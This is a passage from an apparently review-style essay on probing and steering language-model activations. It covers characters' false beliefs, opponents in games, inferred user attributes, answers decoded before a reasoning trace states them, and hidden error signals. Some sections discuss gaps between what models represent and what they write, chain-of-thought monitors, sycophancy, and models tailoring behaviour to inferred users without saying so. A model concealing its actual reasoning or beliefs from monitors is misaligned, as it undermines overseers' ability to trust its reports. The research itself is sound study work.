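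The same check could be applied to Noor's story. Mistral-7B usually answered false-belief questions wrongly, even though a probe could usually decode the character's belief. If the model is just biased towards answering with what is actually in the pitcher, it should still give "oat" a higher probability when Noor misses the swap than when she sees it. Comparing the two versions of each story would test this without access to activations.

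The readout does not account for every gap. Villuri and colleagues also gave models descriptions of an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. On long paths, the smallest model's margin and the probe both did little better than chance. On paths of two or three moves, where the model had only partly worked out the answer, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than any on the logic task. The games may be closer to this case, since the models' beliefs in them are often far from accurate. The comparison is loose, though, because the models Villuri and colleagues tested have at most 8 billion parameters and judged logic and positions, not other players.

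### Separate directions for knowing and saying

If a model's words differ from what a probe decodes, its activations may contain one signal for the truth and another for what it will say. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for both signals using maths problems. They took 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, in which a necessary fact is missing or two statements contradict each other. Models often invent answers to the unsolvable ones.

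The researchers trained two linear probes on the same activations. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is solvable. The verbalization probe predicts whether the model's written response treats the problem as solvable, as judged by another language model. The cosine between two probes' directions is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Model | Knowledge (AUC) | Verbalization (AUC) | Cosine |
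|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent what they know and what they say separately. The cosines between the two probe directions are well below 1, but well above the roughly 0 expected of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two probes trained on different halves of the same data would also have a cosine below 1. Comparing the results with that cosine would show how much of the difference is noise and how much is a real separation.

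The verbalization probe's task is also easier. The researchers read activations at 20 points spread across each response, by which time the model may already have written that the problem is contradictory. In that case, the probe only has to detect that statement.

When the prompt included a hint that Gemma 4 31B could declare a problem unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's verdict changed for 34.6% of the unsolvable problems, and only the knowledge probe's verdict changed for 6.6%. With an added statement that the problem was very likely unsolvable, the figures were 55.2% and 8.4%. The researchers take this to mean that hints affect what a model writes more than what it internally represents.

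The way the probes were trained could by itself produce much of this difference. Both learned from responses to a mix of all the prompts. A problem's true status is the same under every prompt, so training rewards the knowledge probe for ignoring hints. The model's statements do change with the prompt, so the verbalization probe has to track those changes. A better test would train both probes on prompts without hints and apply them to prompts with hints. Pushing activations along these directions also left the rates at which Gemma and Llama declared problems unsolvable unchanged, which is another reason for caution.

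Sobotka and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in the A-or-B game. They trained probes on the activations from just before the model's move to predict what the same model would say about its opponent in the separate run. What the model would say was easier to decode than the truth. The activations therefore contain information about both the model's mistaken statement and a better estimate, and a probe's output depends on which one it was trained to find. This makes it hard to call either one the model's real belief about its opponent based on decoding alone.

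### Beliefs about the user

Chatbots also form estimates of the person they are talking to. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 13 user attributes, from gender and education to trust in AI, using the model's stated beliefs as labels instead of the users' true attributes. They argue that the true attributes are the wrong standard because the probes should show who the model takes the user to be. To get the labels, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation, rotating the options and averaging the results to reduce the effect of a preference for certain letters. The probes then had to predict these stated beliefs from activations at the end of the conversation, before any question was asked.

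On real and adversarial conversations, the probes predicted the stated beliefs moderately well. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a probe finds with the share of its findings that are right, were between 0.70 and 0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Before anyone asked a model about the user, its activations therefore contained much of what it would say.

For comparison, Holmov and colleagues trained other probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. The near-perfect scores evidently reflected the cue more than any general estimate of the user. Other probes of attributed beliefs may have the same problem, including those trained on stories with a sentence stating that a character does not see something.

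*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) also trains probes on models' statements about the user, to find the assumptions behind flattering replies.

Probes trained on a model's own answers do not have the poker probe's unfair advantage of being trained on the true answers. But they cannot reveal that a model represents more than it states, because they are trained only to predict what it states. If a model internally represented a user as a child but always answered "adult", a perfect probe would decode "adult". To have a chance of finding the difference, researchers would need a second probe trained on users' real ages and a baseline trained on the text of the conversation.

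Models may also act on estimates they never mention. Holmov and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is but rarely say so. A belief that a model states only when asked is of limited use to someone reading its ordinary output.

### The same games with written reasoning

In one set of experiments, Sobotka and colleagues repeated the questions about strategies, cards, words and players with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let both write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. The stated beliefs of these two models were much more accurate in almost every case. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without a scratchpad, did about as well as the best open-weight model or slightly better. Its accuracy also fell as the number of inference steps grew.

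The researchers did not run the same model with and without a scratchpad, so the improvement could come from the scratchpad, the stronger models or both. They also read some of Claude's reasoning and report that Claude states beliefs about the opponent's strategy before choosing a move. This is the closest the study comes to examining beliefs stated in a trace, but the researchers do not report how often these statements appear or how accurate they are.

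Outsiders cannot see the activations of GPT-5 or Claude, so they cannot decode beliefs to compare with those models' statements. Sobotka and colleagues warn that even a closer match between a decoded belief and a stated one would not show that the stated belief reflects what drives the model's move.

Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B can both write reasoning traces, and anyone can read their activations. In poker, a researcher could decode the model's belief about the opponent's card from its activations before the trace begins, record each card the trace mentions, and compare both with the card the opponent actually holds.

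## Decoded answers tracked along a reasoning trace

A model may change its belief about an opponent's card while it writes, so a researcher would need many readings along the trace to follow it. Boppana and colleagues took repeated readings, but of the model's belief about the answer to a question rather than its estimate of another player. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a general-knowledge benchmark, and many of its questions mainly test recall. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to answer.

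### Three readings of an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues estimate a model's eventual answer partway through its reasoning trace in three ways. First, they apply a probe to the activations so far. Second, they force an early answer by closing the reasoning, starting the answer line and recording how likely the model is to write each letter next. Third, they show the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask which option the model will choose. They tell the monitor not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text does not yet lean towards an option.

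The target for all three readings is the letter that the model eventually gives, even if that letter is wrong. At each position t, the researchers define

performativity(t) = accuracy of the probe or forced answer − accuracy of the monitor.

A large value means that the activations, or an early answer, reveal the model's choice sooner than its text does.

The probe is more flexible than the linear probes in earlier sections, which read one token's vector. This one, an attention probe, reads the vectors of every token up to t. In a basic version,

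a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ exp(q · h_j), and prediction = softmax(W Σ a_i h_i + b),

where h_i is the vector for token i, the sums run over all tokens up to t, and training sets q, W and b. The vector q determines which tokens count most, and their weighted average then goes into an ordinary linear classifier.

For R1 on MMLU, the best attention probe predicted the final letter with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in each trace. The best single-token linear probe reached 31.9%, where chance is about 25%. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a write-up of a mentorship project, reports a similar result for Gemma-3 27B on 500 two-option questions. Its linear probes for the correct answer stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260, and matched the model's accuracy only in the last ten tokens.

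Boppana and colleagues infer that a model updates its answer at particular tokens rather than keeping it at every token. If the activations at the end of the question already contain the answer, the attention probe can find it there from every later position. A steady reading of 90% along a trace would then show that the answer is somewhere in the activations so far, but those at the most recent tokens might contain nothing about it.

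### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers often gave R1's final letter from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could infer it. On a question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option more than 90% confidence from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, by contrast, the written reasoning first favoured option B. At step 38 it identified a difference between versions of the language, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to C.

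On GPQA-Diamond, all three readings started with low accuracy and improved gradually together. The probe averaged 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss. The probes' training data came only from MMLU, so part of the drop could come from the change of questions, although fine-tuning on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference. Forced answering involves no training and shows the same contrast, which makes it more likely that the contrast comes from the models.

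Results from smaller models distilled from R1 fit the same explanation. Average probe accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% for the one with 32 billion, and the gap between probe and monitor was narrower in the smaller models, especially in the first half of the trace. A small model may have to work out in writing an answer that R1 can recall from memory.

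The gap between the probe and the monitor at the start of a trace is weak evidence of performative reasoning, because the monitor has only the question and must not solve it. Any model that can answer without reasoning will show a large gap there, even if it goes on to write openly. How long the gap lasts is more informative. The comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on labelled traces, while the monitor had only its instructions. A text classifier trained on the same traces would be a fairer baseline.

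### Backtracking and early exit

A trace that contains "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" appears to record a change of mind. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label every step that read as backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. For R1 on MMLU, this was 215 of 522 traces.

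| Model, on MMLU | Such steps per 100, always confident | Such steps per 100, other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Expressions of doubt are about half as common when the activations strongly favor one answer. But the two columns mostly compare different questions, and an easy question would produce both high confidence and little doubt. The result does not show that the model's belief about the answer changes when it writes a particular "Wait".

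Boppana and colleagues also counted how often reconsiderations followed a shift of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and gpt-oss showed a different pattern again. The results also changed considerably with other window lengths and thresholds. They conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between shifts and reconsiderations.

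Early exit stops the model once the probe is confident enough and uses the probe's prediction as the answer. The savings for R1 below are for a confidence threshold of 95%.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved on MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy kept on MMLU | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond | 100.8% | 98.2% |

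The accuracy rows show accuracy with early exit as a share of the model's accuracy with its full trace. On MMLU, early exit reduced the number of correct answers by about 3% for R1 and 5% for gpt-oss. This loss is small relative to the number of tokens saved, but a model that continues after reaching high confidence may sometimes catch a mistake. Boppana and colleagues accept that continuing can be rational when only accuracy matters, and they say that "performative" does not imply deception. Training rewards correct answers, so a trace only has to be useful to the model that writes it and doesn't have to state a conclusion promptly.

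### The next word as a rival explanation

When a model weighs several options in a reasoning trace, it has to name them. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name, and a probe's output might reflect this upcoming mention rather than the model's answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates the two by training one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned in the text and another to predict the final answer, both from the same positions.

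Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, such as chains of rules. They asked models to write out their reasoning, kept the traces that ended correctly, and took a reading just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided that the right one had not yet appeared. The next candidate and the final answer always differ at that point. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. Since the next candidate is never the right one, the fair baseline for predicting it is 1/(K−1). The researchers compare how far each probe exceeds its baseline:

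gap = (accuracy on next candidate − its baseline) − (accuracy on final answer − its baseline).

| Model and task | Next candidate (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.51 |

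The last row is weaker evidence, because some of its positions come after the trace has already named the right answer.

Han and colleagues measured the final-answer probe's accuracy around the point where Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. A researcher who took only the 86% reading would see what looks like a firm belief.

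Despite the low scores elsewhere, the activations there may still contain the answer in a form the probe cannot detect. To check the probe's sensitivity, the researchers added an artificial answer signal to the activations, and the probe recovered it above the observed level even at a tenth of the full strength. In an exploratory test, they replaced the vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another's. The next candidate changed accordingly in 70% of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the vectors alone. The candidate the model is about to write can therefore change without changing its conclusion, though the researchers did not decide in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as none.

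Han and colleagues also tried conditions closer to those of *Reasoning Theater*. They ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, trained attention probes over the whole trace on MMLU-Redux, and tested them on 467 other MMLU questions. The order of the two probes reversed. At one of the two layers chosen beforehand, the final-answer probe beat a baseline of always naming the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the next-option probe beat its baseline by 23. These margins are not directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next option keeps changing.

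This final-answer probe was probably not reading the next word or solving the questions itself. It predicted well even at positions before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time.

The two sets of results come from different models, tasks, positions and types of probe, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes did not train. The task could plausibly explain why the results differ. Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance on DecisionDepth when it had to answer without reasoning, so it probably had no early answer for a probe to find, whereas many MMLU questions require only recall. This explanation would fit the difference that Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions.

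The finding that answers can be decoded early on easy questions therefore still holds, and the Qwen3-8B result supports it independently. The early-exit savings also hold, because they rest on measured accuracy, whatever the probe detects. The evidence that a decodable answer is a settled decision is weaker. Forced answering gives some support, since it shows that R1 could often have given the same letter at once, but a model that can give an answer may still change it. The timing of shifts around words like "Wait" is the most doubtful finding, because a sudden jump towards option C could simply mean that the model is about to write "C". Han and colleagues' models have at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how strongly the next word affects probes on R1 or gpt-oss 120B.

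### Signals of error in the chain

Other probes track whether the reasoning is going wrong, without predicting a particular answer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models solve maths problems in writing and trained a linear probe on the last token of each trace to predict whether the final answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe separated wrong traces from correct ones with an AUC of 0.953 on 200 new problems. The model's stated confidence reached an AUC of only 0.674. It gave an average confidence of 4.87 out of 5 when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong.

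The result for this model is unusually high. On new problems, the probes for the other four models tested this way scored between 0.72 and 0.85. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had the highest score of the four.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models internally detect errors that don't show in their text. But the probe may simply detect hard problems. Models make more mistakes on these, so a measure of difficulty would separate right from wrong traces fairly well without registering any error. To rule this out, the researchers had models attempt the same problem several times and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts. Across the 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B got right on some attempts and wrong on others, wrong attempts averaged 0.48 and right ones 0.28. The difference was slight for a 14-billion-parameter model. For the reasoning model, right attempts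 scored higher, but not significantly.

Another of their experiments points more strongly to difficulty. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 attempts at each problem, and they used the probe to pick the one it rated least likely to be wrong.

| Way of choosing among 12 attempts | Correct |
|---|---|
| At random | 56% |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 62% |
| Majority vote | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% |

Using the probe to choose among attempts barely beat random selection, and for Qwen2.5-7B it did slightly worse than random. If the probe separated right from wrong attempts at the same problem with an AUC near 0.95, the chosen attempts should come fairly close to the 88%. Much of the high AUC must therefore come from differences between problems.

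Problem difficulty could also explain the evidence that the signal is present from the first step. A probe on the first step's activations scored 0.787, while a classifier using only that step's words scored 0.590. But the activations also contain information about the problem, which the classifier was not given. Giving the classifier the problem as well would show how much of the gap is due to something other than difficulty.

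Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because they could not use it to improve the reasoning. Steering away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points, and asking the model to try again lowered it by three points. Mixing in activations from correct traces in equal parts reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero. The drop to zero shows that this edit broke the model's processing, so it is a poor test of what the signal normally does. Han and colleagues had a similar problem when steering changed none of 400 answers in a preliminary check, and they declared the experiment uninterpretable. Yuan and colleagues' results support the narrower conclusion that these edits do not repair reasoning.

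Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, avoided part of the difficulty problem by creating the errors themselves. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier step was either correct or contained a wrong value, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.98 for all five model variants. When the researchers left one type of error out of training, such as off-by-one values, the probe still detected it with an AUC above 0.91. Yet the four variants without a reasoning mode never expressed doubt in their text. When asked to rate their confidence, the models almost always chose one of the two extremes, and were wrong about equally often at both.

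The same probe did no better than chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53). This does not contradict Yuan and colleagues, because their probe was trained on final outcomes and this one was trained only to recognise a corrupted step. There were also few failures to predict, because an error can only spoil a problem that the model would otherwise solve. With no planted error, the four variants without a reasoning mode solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, and Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode solved 12.8%.

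Saying that the model "knows" about the error may overstate the result, since the wrong value is visible in the prompt and a model might represent the mismatch without drawing any conclusion from it. Goel and colleagues claim only that the signal is decodable. When they had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged far fewer traces but accuracy did not improve, so the direction the probe detects probably does not cause the wrong answers.

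In a trace about Noor, an error probe might warn that the model's answer is unreliable, but it would not identify the belief the model attributes to her about which milk is in the pitcher.

### From the answer to the character's belief

No published study appears to have decoded a character's belief at successive tokens of a reasoning trace. Sobotka and colleagues come closest by decoding an opponent's hidden card, but they do so only once, when the model is about to choose its move.

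Probes can track intermediate quantities as well as final answers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains probes at the end of each reasoning step to recover quantities such as how many brackets are still open in a sequence. Probes trained the same way could target what Noor believes at the point in the story that the trace has reached.

Such a probe might lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to Noor. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decodes the state of a small grid world from an agent's activations before and after it reasons about what to do. After the reasoning, accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1% for the agent's exact position, out of 39 possible squares, and from 100% to 89.5% for whether it held a key. As with the misleading sentence about a water valve, the model may only have stopped carrying the information to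 the token the probe reads.

A more basic problem is that false-belief tests usually ask what the character thinks, so the right answer is the same as her belief. Probes trained on the model's final answers and on Noor's beliefs would therefore have the same labels, and a probe's success would not show whether it had learned the answer or the belief.

Other questions about the same story distinguish them. Suppose the pitcher first contains soy milk, and a colleague, Sam, sees this before he goes home. Noor then empties the pitcher and fills it with oat milk, and her coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk while Noor is busy.

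| Question | Correct answer | Noor's belief | Actual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Noor think is in the pitcher? | Oat | Oat | Almond |
| What is in the pitcher? | Almond | Oat | Almond |
| What does Sam think is in the pitcher? | Soy | Oat | Almond |

An answer probe should follow the second column and change with every question, while a probe for Noor's belief should give "oat" every time. Getting "oat" on the question about the world is not enough to show that a probe tracks Noor's belief, because it might only be detecting a milk that is no longer in the pitcher. The question about Sam helps rule this out by adding a second outdated milk. Activations can support more than one such reading at once, at least in a simple setting. Li and colleagues trained separate probes on a video model for a character's perspective and an all-knowing perspective, using the same inputs, and found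 individual attention heads from which both probes worked.

Researchers would also need to vary the order of events and characters across stories. Prakash and colleagues found that models label characters and drinks by order of mention, so a probe trained only on this version might learn to pick out whichever milk the story mentions second.

Reordering the answer options can also show whether a probe tracks an option's letter instead of Noor's belief. Boppana and colleagues' probes predict a letter from A to D. If "oat" moves from option A to option C between prompts, only a probe that tracks the letter should change its output. This matters for theory-of-mind tests because *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that reasoning models often pick the likeliest match from the list instead of working out an answer. Reordering cannot distinguish Noor's belief from the answer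 "oat", though, because both stay the same, so it has to accompany the other questions. Withholding the options until the trace ends would be a stricter test.

A model can answer the questions about the pitcher and about Sam without considering Noor, and the patching evidence suggests that models often work out a character's belief only when a question calls for it. If a probe then failed to find "oat", the model might not have estimated her belief at that moment. A better question would be whether Noor is right about what is in the pitcher. The model has to work out her belief to answer it, but the answer is "no" rather than the name of a milk.

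Even with this question, a probe could be decoding the model's next word instead of Noor's belief. Just before "oat" in "Noor thinks it contains oat milk", both are oat. They would differ in an earlier sentence of the same trace such as "Her coworker swapped it for almond milk". Just before "almond", Noor's belief is oat, but the next milk the model will name is almond and its final answer will be "no". A probe that decoded "oat" there could not be reading the upcoming milk name or the final answer.

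## Steering belief representations and the effect on answers and actions

Even if a probe decoded "oat" just before the model wrote "almond", the model's answer might not depend on the information the probe used. Steering tests this by adding a direction to the activations and checking whether the answer changes. A steering vector is the same for every story, whereas a patch copies a vector from one particular story. The steering vector contains no information about which milk Noor has in mind, so it must work either by favouring one kind of answer in every story or by strengthening something the model has already computed.

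### Two ways to find a direction

One way is to use the weights of a trained probe. If z is the output of an attention head, the steered output is

z′ = z + ασθ,

where θ is the direction of the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. Zhu and colleagues applied this to the heads with the most accurate probes. They searched for the best strength and number of heads.

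The other way needs no probe. Researchers collect N prompts p, each with one completion that has the property they want (c⁺) and one that lacks it (c⁻). They then average the difference in activations at layer l:

v_l = (1/N) Σ [a_l(p, c⁺) − a_l(p, c⁻)], and a_l′ = a_l + αv_l.

Bortoletto and colleagues applied this method, contrastive activation addition, to the residual stream. It needs one vector per layer, or 80 for Llama-2-70B, whereas the first method needs a probe for each of that model's 5,120 heads.

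A probe's weights and the difference in average activations between two beliefs can point in different directions, even when both are computed from the same data. Suppose one number in the activations is a belief signal plus some noise, and a second number contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). The difference in averages points along (1, 0), because only the first number changes with the belief. The probe reads the belief well, but steering with its weights would also change the second number, which the model may use for something else.

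### Steering Mistral-7B's answers

Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B what the character in each story believed while they steered it in one of four directions.

| Direction | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
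| Towards "true for the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Pushing towards "true for the character" had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about what is actually true may outweigh the effect of this push. Another possible reason is that each question has exactly one option that is true for Noor, so pushing in this direction does not make either milk a more likely answer.

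The last direction, from the four-class probe, does favour one answer. In a false-belief story, "oat" is both false in fact and believed by Noor, so steering pushes the model towards the right answer. In a true-belief story, neither option meets both conditions, because Noor's belief matches the facts. The "false in fact" part of the direction can still favour "oat", which is now wrong. This would explain why false-belief accuracy doubled while true-belief accuracy fell by ten points. Steering away from "true in fact", without using the protagonist label, produced about half of the false-belief gain.

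The asymmetry suggests that the direction acts partly as a general bias towards attributing false beliefs. We can estimate the size of this bias by assuming that the model's preference for the actual milk follows a bell curve across stories, with the same width for both versions, and that steering shifts both curves equally. A shift that lowers true-belief accuracy from 95% to 85% would then raise false-belief accuracy from 33% to about 57%. The observed accuracy was 66%, so bias may account for most of the gain but probably not all. The estimate is rough, partly because Zhu and colleagues attribute some of the true-belief losses to replies that gave no usable answer.

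In DeepSeek-7B, the gain looks even more like bias. Steering with the same kind of direction raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, compared with 40% for a random direction. In nearly all the other stories, the steered model got exactly one version right, as would happen if it gave the same answer whether or not the character saw the event.

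Zhu and colleagues also tested whether directions found with these questions carry over to two related tasks. In the action task, the model predicts what Noor will do, such as use the milk in the pitcher or go back to the fridge for oat milk. In the belief task, it reads what she does and infers what she believes. On the action task, the directions raised Mistral-7B's false-belief accuracy from 30% to 40% and barely changed its true-belief accuracy. On the belief task, false-belief accuracy rose by 16 points and true-belief accuracy fell by 18. The model therefore chose the false belief more often in both the true-belief and false-belief versions of the belief task, by about the same amount, and became no better at telling the two versions apart.

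### Contrastive vectors in Llama-2

Bortoletto and colleagues obtained much larger gains with average-difference vectors. They computed the vectors from questions about what a character believes given what she saw, then used them on all three tasks. The table shows the share of stories with both versions answered correctly, before and after steering.

| Model | Belief from what she saw | Her action | Belief from her action |
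|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% → 54% | 44% → 54% | 44% → 54% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55% → 57% | 37% → 53% | 55% → 57% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35% → 66% | 37% → 55% | 33% → 59% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47% → 91% | 38% → 54% | 31% → 87% |
| Llama-2-70B | 78% → 95% | 48% → 73% | 32% → 83% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56% → 89% | 52% → 60% | 52% → 80% |

The result for Llama-2-13B-chat on the first task is the most impressive. Steering raised accuracy on both true-belief stories (84% to 97%) and false-belief stories (56% to 94%), so a general bias towards false beliefs cannot explain the improvement. The share of stories where the model got the true-belief version right but the false-belief version wrong fell from 37% to 6%. Probe-weight steering raised the share with both versions right to only 59%, but it changed selected attention heads instead of the residual stream, so the comparison does not show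 which formula gives the better direction.

The results for the smallest models probably have little to do with beliefs. Without steering, Llama-2-7B scored exactly 44% on true-belief stories, on false-belief stories and on both together, in all three tasks. It must therefore have got both versions of each story right or both wrong, although the right answer differs between them. The simplest explanation is that the model always picked the same letter and that the right option had the same letter in both versions of a story. Pythia-1B also scored 44% on all nine measures, and steering it along probe weights moved all nine to exactly 54%. The steering may only have switched the model from "a" to "b". A model that ignores the story can get both versions right about half the time, so scores of 54% or 57% show very little about beliefs, though 91% is well above that level.

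Bortoletto and colleagues also list a separate layer and strength for each score, which suggests that they reported the best setting for each. This matters most for Llama-2-7B, whose three steered scores on the first task come from different layers, while those for Llama-2-13B-chat all use the same layer and strength. The vectors used on the other two tasks still come from the first task, but the settings differ, so the transfer may have required some retuning.

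### Perspective-taking or the correct option

Bortoletto and colleagues interpret their vectors as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But each pair contrasts a right completion with a wrong one, so the vectors might represent that an option is correct, and nothing specific to other minds.

The formula shows why we cannot use the pairs to separate these readings. Let u be the difference in activations between a statement that is true for Noor and one that is false for her, and let t be the difference between a statement that is actually true and one that is actually false. In a true-belief story, the right completion is true both for Noor and in fact, so the pair contributes u + t. In a false-belief story, the right completion is true for Noor but actually false, so the pair contributes u − t. If the data contain equal numbers of each, t cancels out and the average is u.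 But in every pair, the completion that is true for Noor is also the right answer.

Both readings require the model to have useful information about each story. The right answer is "oat" in one version and "almond" in the other. A fixed vector raised both scores in Llama-2-13B-chat, which it could do only by making the model rely more on what distinguishes the versions. The vector might direct the model towards Noor's point of view, or make it favour whichever option it has computed to be correct.

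The transfer results fit either reading, since all three tasks have a right and a wrong option and draw on the same set of stories. The smaller gains on the action task may slightly favour a link with belief. But in the examples Bortoletto and colleagues print, the two belief tasks share the same answer options, such as "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", while the action task has different ones. A vector sensitive to this wording could also improve the belief tasks more than the action task.

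The control task does not settle the question either. It replaces the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, so there is no change for Noor to miss. Steering raised Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy there from 84% to 97%, and Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that steering does not harm other abilities. If these figures are right, a "correct option" vector should also produce a large gain, because Noor's view matches reality in these stories. The figures also need checking. For all 12 models, the control scores before and after steering are identical to the true-belief scores in the main experiment, which would be surprising for two sets of stories.

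A better test would add the vector while asking the model what is actually in the pitcher in a false-belief story. If the vector encodes perspective-taking, it should pull the answer towards "oat", which is what Noor believes. If it encodes the correct option, it should leave the answer at "almond" or make "almond" more likely. Researchers could also build a vector from right and wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. If that vector improved false-belief accuracy as much as the original did, the perspective-taking interpretation would be hard to defend.

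### Vectors for the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs in which neither side was right or wrong. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, they compared activations at the last token of matching prompts, one with the "thinks" ending and the other with "goes to get", and averaged the differences to get a "think" vector. For each story they tested, they computed the vector from the other stories so that it could not contain details of that one. Adding or subtracting the vector had the clearest effects in layers 10 to 12.

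| Wording | Belief | Accuracy when adding the vector | Accuracy when subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goes to get" | False | Higher | Lower |
| "goes to get" | True | Lower | Higher |
| "thinks" | False | Lower | Lower |
| "thinks" | True | Little change | Higher |

Most of these effects occur because adding the vector pushes answers towards the object's original location, as the word "thinks" does, and subtracting it pushes them away. This doesn't explain why adding the vector also lowered accuracy when the prompt already said "thinks" and the belief was false. The model was already near its maximum score in that case, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the redundant signal disrupted it.

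The vector may contain more than the meaning of "thinks", because the two endings also differ in grammar and only one describes the character going somewhere. Kouwenhoven and colleagues want to repeat the analysis with other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume", and suggest asking the model factual questions about the same stories while steering it.

The pattern in the table resembles Mistral-7B's trade-off between false-belief and true-belief stories, so Zhu and colleagues' most effective direction may have partly the same effect as the word "thinks".

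### From beliefs to actions

Predicting what Noor will do requires a further step after working out what she believes, and models often get it wrong even without steering. In benchmark results that Zhu and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 correctly identified the character's belief in 98% of false-belief stories but her action in only 81%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 69% and 19%. Steering also had less effect on actions. The direction for belief questions doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on false-belief stories, but the corresponding direction for action questions raised accuracy on those questions only from 30% to 41%.

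Sobotka and colleagues tested steering in games, where the model has to choose its own action. They added probe weights to the residual stream to change the model's estimate of how its opponent plays, which card the opponent holds, or which secret word is in play. They then compared the steered model's choices with those it made when the estimate was true. For example, they steered the model towards believing its opponent held a high card, and compared its bets with those it made when the opponent did hold one.

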